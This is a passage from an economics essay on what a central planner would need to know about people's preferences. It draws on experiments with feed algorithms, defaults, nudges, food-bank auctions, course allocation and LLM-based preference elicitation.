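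All these experiments took away something people had used for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the ranked feed on and turning it off, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the study.

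Among that quarter, switching to the ranked feed moved an index of opinions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Switching the ranked feed off had no measurable effect on people already using it. Neither change affected which party people identified with.

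Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arose because the ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following those activists after the feed changed, so switching the algorithm off didn't remove its influence. The same problem could mislead planners who make a wrong forecast on purpose to test whether their forecasts shape demand. If earlier forecasts had already given people a taste for bread makers, cutting the supply for a month might not change demand, and the planners would wrongly conclude that they had never influenced anyone.

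The users who switched to the ranked feed are not typical, since they had earlier chosen the chronological feed over the default. The experiment also did not show that their underlying values had changed. Participants ranked policy areas by priority, and those who switched placed more weight on issues such as crime and immigration. They may have come to care more about crime, or they may have seen more posts about it and concluded that it was more common.

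The table gives these results in standard deviations so that they can be compared. When people are evenly split between two options, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so switching one voter in a hundred is an effect of 0.02 standard deviations.

| Influence | What it was meant to move | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation with a chatbot | Views on basic income | 0.36 |
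| X's ranked feed, switched on | Views on policy and current events | 0.12 |
| Campaign contact on ballot measures | Votes | 0.06 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | Views on basic income | 0.034 |
| Late campaign contact in general elections | Votes | 0.003 |
| X's ranked feed, switched off | Views on policy and current events | None detected |
| Facebook and Instagram feeds, altered | Polarisation and ratings of candidates | None detected |

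The first and fifth rows differ partly because one measures survey opinions, which people can easily change, and the other measures votes. Experiments on individuals may also understate what a feed does to a population, because each participant's friends kept using the ordinary feed. The Music Lab experiment showed that people are influenced by what others choose, so if a company changed everybody's feed at once, those influences could reinforce one another.

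### When one side controls the channel

Campaigns and advertisers have opponents, but some governments have silenced theirs. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared German districts with better and worse access to radio, before and after an abrupt change in who controlled it. Between 1929 and 1932, when political news was hostile to the Nazis, access to radio reduced the Nazi vote. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and his party took over the broadcasts. By the election in early March, the earlier effect had vanished.

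Much else happened in those weeks, including a wave of violence against the Nazis' opponents. But the violence was not confined to districts with good reception, so it can't easily explain why the gap between them and other districts changed. Later broadcasts were most effective at getting people to denounce Jews to the authorities where antisemitism had a long history, and they backfired where it had been weak. So even a broadcaster with a monopoly was much better at strengthening existing hostility than at creating it.

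A government can also influence people by keeping information from them. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students never used it, and those who did spent very little time on foreign news. Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to visit Western news sites by temporarily paying them to take quizzes about the coverage. These students kept reading the sites after the payments stopped. They learned about events the government had suppressed, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy.

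The censors therefore didn't need to make foreign news impossible to reach. Most students didn't look for it because they had no experience of what it offered. A planner who kept a product out of the shops might likewise hear few complaints from people who had never tried it, and could easily mistake their silence for a lack of interest.

These students mainly changed their beliefs about the country. As with the Chinese schoolbooks, it's less clear that their values changed.

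### Defaults

A planner can influence what a population chooses without broadcasting anything, by deciding how the options appear. Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, ran an experiment with nearly 42,000 German households that visited an electricity supplier's website. Some had to tick a box to get slightly more expensive green electricity, while for others the box was already ticked. Of the households that bought a contract, 7.2% chose green electricity when the box started unticked and 69.1% when it was already ticked.

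Those contracts are weak evidence of what the buyers wanted. If the two groups were alike, a rough calculation suggests that about 7% wanted green electricity enough to ask for it, 31% disliked it enough to refuse it, and the other 62% took whatever the supplier had selected. Planners who looked only at sales would conclude that most households wanted green electricity in one case and hardly any did in the other, although the only difference was whether the box was already ticked.

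The effect of a default can shrink over time. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) reported that when one American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, participation rose from under half to 86%. But some people would have started saving anyway, and others later leave their jobs and withdraw the money. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) accounted for this in nine such plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income.

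Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves the options and prices largely unchanged. Other nudges include reminders, simpler forms and messages about what the neighbours do. Researchers disagree about how well nudges work on average. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of the open conversation about basic income. The average for defaults was higher, at about 0.62.

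However, journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked, which makes the average of published results too high. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged this problem. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022), a reply to their paper, used the pattern of published results to estimate how many failures were missing. The adjusted average was 0.04, with a range from 0 to 0.14. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies go unpublished, and a few nudges could still work very well even if the average is near zero.

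Trials run by government teams can avoid this problem, because researchers can obtain all the results, including the failures. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) examined 126 trials by two American "nudge units", covering more than 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted, such as paying a bill or signing up for a programme, by 1.4 percentage points. In comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication. An effect of 1.4 points is roughly 0.04 standard deviations, close to Maier and colleagues' figure.

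We can infer little about defaults from that small average, because the government units seldom tested them. The units mostly sent letters, emails and reminders, which people can ignore. Unlike advertisements, which fail if nobody looks at them, defaults work best on people who aren't paying attention.

### What limits persuaders, and which limits a planner would escape

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy but getting people's attention is hard. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A chatbot's arguments may cost almost nothing to produce, but the total falls by only a quarter to a half because reaching people is still expensive.

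A central system would have much less trouble getting people's attention, because people have to eat and would see whatever it put in the shops. It would also have to set defaults, since it would need to choose what goes into a ration, a standard flat or a weekly grocery box before the household asks for a change.

In Hayek's view, rivals stop any one producer from determining what people want. A single planner would also lack such rivals, and to replace them, somebody would have to be free to criticise the plan and to sell, or at least describe, alternatives. A planned economy could allow this, and its planner would have less power to persuade people if there were a free press and independent shops for new products.

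Distrust would be the hardest limit on a planner's influence to overcome. Users of the stealth chatbot became a little warier after a few brief mentions of basic income, and Nazi radio alienated some of its listeners. People who can't leave a system can still stop believing what it tells them, and may assume that any product being promoted is in surplus. Labels and announcements would then be less effective, but defaults would lose little of their influence, because a household that distrusts the planner may still not get round to changing its weekly box.

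## What a central system would have to know, and how else it could find out

Planners can often forecast how much coffee and tea a whole population will drink, but to fill each household's weekly box well, they need to know things the totals leave out. A household may dislike half of what is in its box and still never get round to changing it. If the price of coffee doubles, one household may switch to tea while another gives up biscuits to keep drinking coffee. If their usual coffee runs out, some people will take another brand and others will go without. None of them has said what they would pay for a product that isn't on sale yet.

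The planner also needs to know how strongly people want things. If two families both rank the only flat with a garden first, their rankings don't settle who should have it. That depends on how much each family would mind getting a flat without one.

### A billion baskets

Suppose a household can take or leave each of 30 goods. Each extra good doubles the number of possible baskets, so there are 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, non-empty baskets. The value of a good can depend on what else is in the basket. Flour, for example, is worth more to someone who has a bread maker. To describe its wants completely, the household would have to put a value on every basket. At one basket a second, without a break, this would take about 34 years.

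Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, asked whether a cleverer procedure could avoid this, for example by asking only about the baskets that might matter. In their model, L separate items are to be divided among several people, who all answer honestly. The aim is to find the division with the highest total value, which is the sum of the money values people place on their own shares.

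"The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices" (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any procedure that always finds the best division of a set of items must also find prices at which each person would choose the share they get. If people's valuations can take any form, these may have to include a price for every basket of items, not just for each item, and the prices may have to differ between people. In the worst case, dividing L items requires communicating at least 2^L − 1 numbers, as many as one person would need to state a value for every possible basket.

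An example with two people and two goods shows why the procedure can't safely skip a question.

| | Bread maker only | Flour only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to Ann | £30 | £10 | £60 |
| Worth to Bob | £50 | £30 | £60 |

The total value is £60 however the planner divides these goods. But if flour alone were worth £11 to Ann, it would be best to give her the flour and Bob the bread maker, for a total of £61. A planner who never asked Ann about flour alone could not know this. With 30 goods, the same problem can arise for any of the billion baskets.

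Accepting a slightly worse division doesn't much reduce the information a planner needs in the worst case. With two people, a planner can guarantee at least half the highest possible total value by giving everything to the person who values the full set of goods more. According to Nisan and Segal's formula, guaranteeing any more than half takes at least 155 million bits of information for 30 goods. No person could supply that much, though a phone could easily store it.

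This limit applies to markets as well as planners. Supermarkets don't set a separate price for every possible basket, so they would also allocate goods badly if people's wants were as complicated as the proof allows.

### Why real wants may be simpler

If the value of a basket is the sum of the values of its items, 30 numbers describe a household's preferences over 30 goods. Nisan and Segal show that one price per item is then enough to support the best division of the goods. One price per item is also enough if the goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never makes anybody buy less of another. Coffee and tea are substitutes, but coffee and milk may not be, because people who give up coffee may need less milk.

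Even if each item is worth less to a household the more it already has, finding the best division of 30 goods can take about 155 million numbers. But a planner can get at least half the highest possible total value by going through the goods one at a time and giving each to whoever would gain the most from it, given what they already have. This takes only one number per person for each good.

If a person's wants for different goods are nearly independent, describing them takes only a few more numbers than one value per good. Thirty goods make 435 pairs, so a list with a value for every good and an adjustment for every pair would have 465 entries. Most of the adjustments would be zero, since having one good usually doesn't change how much a person values another. Few people, for example, value shampoo differently when they have onions.

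### What Feeding America didn't know

A central system can also give people budgets and let them show what they want by competing for goods. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States, switched to this approach in 2005. Prendergast, who helped design the change, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

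Before 2005, Feeding America offered food to food banks through a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had received compared with the number of poor people in its area. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and a refusal counted against it as if it had accepted. The system achieved its aim, since a food bank with 1% more need received about 1% more food by weight. But it treated a pound of potatoes as equal to a pound of pasta. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest, so it sometimes offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when the warehouse there was already full of them.

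Under the new system, food banks bid for truckloads twice each weekday in an internal currency called shares. Feeding America gives out shares according to need, and every night it redistributes the shares spent that day. Shares can't buy anything else, so a food bank that spends more on cereal has less left for other food. John Arnold, a food bank director on the design committee, told Prendergast that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets, but he later became one of the system's keenest users. The auctions were still running in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

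The bids revealed differences that the centre had not known about. A pound of cereal cost as many shares as about 49 pounds of fresh produce. Many food banks already had so many vegetables from other donors that extra ones were worth almost nothing to them, so the low price doesn't mean that they disliked vegetables.

The food banks' needs also changed quickly. Over five years, those that leaned towards cheaper foods took 20% more of them than an equal division would have provided. Over two-month periods, Prendergast put the figure at 94%, because a food bank short of staples in March might have plenty by June.

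*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. *Choice by Design* (Altmann) estimates that the change was equivalent to a 32.7% increase in the amount of food. An earlier version of that paper put the gain at 17.1%, so the estimate depends heavily on the model.

Altmann attributes 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how strongly they wanted each load, and 48% to letting them see many loads at once before choosing. Most of the rest came from offering each load to every food bank instead of only about ten.

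Anyone who inferred the food banks' preferences from the old system's records would have made mistakes. In Altmann's simulations, food banks were about three times as likely to accept a given load under the queue as under bidding, because they didn't know when they would next be offered something better. A planner who treated every acceptance as a sign of need would have kept sending food to places that could make little use of it. Households living on rations might also take whatever they were offered, and records of their choices would then show wants they didn't have.

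The centre mostly lacked information about food banks' circumstances. Altmann attributes about 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding to changes in their stocks, though this figure is uncertain because Altmann had no inventory data and inferred the stocks from the bids. A computer can easily record stock levels, so a centre connected to every warehouse might have achieved much of the gain without auctions. Feeding America's experience is therefore good evidence that a badly informed centre should ask people what they want, but weak evidence for Buchanan's claim that wants don't exist until people choose.

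### Ten good questions

Food banks have staff who can bid every day, but few households would want to bid for everything they eat. Another approach is to build a model of each person and ask them only about what the model can't predict.

Some business schools, including Wharton, use a system called Course Match to allocate places on courses. Students score each course from 0 to 100, and can add or subtract points for any pair of courses taken together. The software gives students nearly equal budgets of imaginary money and searches for prices at which the courses roughly fill up.

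When the economists Budish and Kessler tested Course Match in a laboratory with 25 courses, students scored only about half of them. Students could also adjust the value of taking two courses together, but they did so for an average of just 1.08 of the 300 possible pairs, and the median student adjusted none. They may have valued courses almost separately, or they may have found the form too much work. About 16% would have preferred a different schedule to the one they got.

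In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) added a neural network for each student, trained on that student's scores. The system shows the student two possible schedules, asks which is better, updates the network with the answer and chooses the next question. The table gives the results of simulations in which students made mistakes like those in the laboratory. A score of 100 is the average student's result when the software has everyone's full preferences.

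| What the software uses | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Students' scores only | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Scores and 10 random questions | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| Scores and 10 chosen questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Scores and 20 chosen questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Full preferences | 100.0 | 73.1 |

The random questions barely helped because, after about five of them, the network could predict over 90% of the answers, but it could predict only 50% to 60% of the answers to the chosen questions. The system keeps a ranked list of schedules and places each new one by comparing it with the schedule in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. With three answers, it can place a schedule among seven others and so learn how it compares with each of them.

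Much of what a shop records resembles the answers to the random questions. If a household buys the same coffee in 50 weeks out of 52, a planner learns nothing new from most of those purchases. The planner might learn more by asking once whether the household would rather have tea or a cheaper coffee if its usual brand ran out. But the simulated students had complete preferences before anyone asked, and real people might form theirs while answering.

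### Agents that answer for people

A language model could answer the questions instead. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, tested a system in which each student writes one description of what they want, such as morning laboratory sessions and an extra day off. A language model then uses the description to choose between pairs of schedules. This raised the value of the courses students received by 19.3%, compared with 14.2% when students answered 20 questions themselves.

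The test favoured the language model, however. The students were simulated, and another language model wrote their descriptions from a full list of their values, so they had no trouble working out what they wanted. Every course also had unlimited places, so students didn't have to compete for them.

A real agent has to rely on what its user tells it and what it can infer from past behaviour. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that language models follow uncommon preferences less reliably and may fall back on stereotypes. People with unusual tastes might therefore gain the least from an agent, even though decisions based on averages already suit them badly.

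Agents have also traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then negotiated for them. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, the trial lasted a week in December 2025. Employees whose agents used a stronger model got better deals, but many didn't notice the difference.

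If agents represented households in a central system, households with better agents might likewise appear to want things more. A planner could prevent this by giving every household the same agent, but then people would depend on the planner's software to represent them to the planner.

### When records decide who gets what

Nisan and Segal assumed that people answer honestly, but a food bank would have a reason to hide some of its stock if the centre sent more food to places with less. The same problem arises whenever a planner uses people's records to decide what they receive.

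Suppose the Greens and the Browns both want the only flat with a garden. Compared with an ordinary flat, it is worth an extra £900 a year to the Greens and £300 to the Browns. The Greens buy ten £2 packets of seeds every spring, and the Browns buy none. The planner has noticed that families who buy more seeds usually care more about having a garden, so it gives the flat to whichever family bought more.

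If nobody knows the rule, the flat goes to the Greens. But if only the Browns find out, they can buy eleven packets for £22 and get a flat worth £300 a year to them. If both families find out, they may compete by buying seeds that neither wants. The planner might then mistake these purchases for a boom in gardening and order more seeds for the following year. If the families instead bid for the flat from equal budgets of tokens that they could also spend on other things, the Greens would probably win and nobody would have to buy unwanted seeds.

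*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) tested a way to reduce this problem in Kenya, using an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. Rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake classified people more accurately than standard algorithms. A planner using this method would give little weight to cheap purchases, such as packets of seeds, and more to behaviour that is harder to fake, such as tending an allotment for ten years.

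People have less reason to distort their records if the records affect only the total that the planner orders. If one household among a million buys extra seeds, the order does not noticeably change. Course Match relies on a similar effect. With many students, no single student can change the prices much, so reporting honestly is close to each student's best strategy.

Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues gave every student a separate network, partly because in a shared network one student's answers could have changed how the software interpreted everybody else's. But Park and colleagues' predictions of individuals improved most when they trained on many people's answers, so a planner might have to give up some accuracy to make manipulation harder.

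Bidding can also reward dishonesty. Feeding America's winners pay what they bid, so they have a reason to bid less than a load is worth to them. Prendergast argued for charging the winner only the second-highest bid, to reduce this strategic bidding, but others on the committee preferred the simpler rule.

AI agents may be more honest than people about preferences, but others could use what the agents reveal against their users. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an AI agent shopped for a consumer whose tastes and identity it knew from a written description. Sellers could infer almost exactly how much the consumer would pay from the agent's statements alone. A central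 system that set individual prices could use the same information to charge each household the most it would pay.

### Which goods would be hardest

Staples such as bread and milk are the easiest goods to plan. The system can stock the shops, adjust output to sales as Cockshott and Cottrell propose, and let people take what they want at the posted price. Dividing identical items also takes much less communication. Nisan and Segal show that for a fixed number of people who care only about how many pints of milk they get, the information needed to come within a given percentage of the best division grows only with the logarithm of the number of pints, so going from a thousand pints to a million roughly doubles it.

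Rare or personal goods, such as wheelchairs and wedding dresses, are harder to predict from records because most people seldom buy them. Other people's purchases can help a planner estimate how many wheelchairs to make, but not which one will suit a particular person. Asking people should work fairly well here, since they have good reason to think carefully about such purchases and make few enough of them for the questions to be worthwhile. Asking works less well when the goods are scarce, because people may then exaggerate their need.

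Asking is much less reliable for new goods. Food banks bid on truckloads that already exist, and students choose among courses they can read about. A planner could make a small batch of a new ice cream and see whether people bought it, but it couldn't test a railway so cheaply. As with the bread makers, a successful trial might also create some of the demand it was meant to measure. Kuznicki accepts that markets have a similar effect, writing that "in a sense they also make preferences", because people can choose only among the options available.

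The hardest goods for a central system are those whose value depends on what other people choose, such as messaging apps. Nisan and Segal's result excludes them by assuming that nobody cares what anyone else gets. Without that assumption, people might have to value every way of dividing the goods among everybody, and 30 goods can be divided among three people in about 206 trillion ways.

In practice, someone choosing a messaging app may only need to know how many of their friends use it. But a group of friends might be happy with either of two apps as long as they all used the same one. If a planner asked each of them which app they wanted, they would answer "whichever the others have". As with the songs in the Music Lab experiment, the planner could know everyone's preferences perfectly and still not know which app they would end up using. If the planner supplied only one of the apps, however,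 they would use that one.
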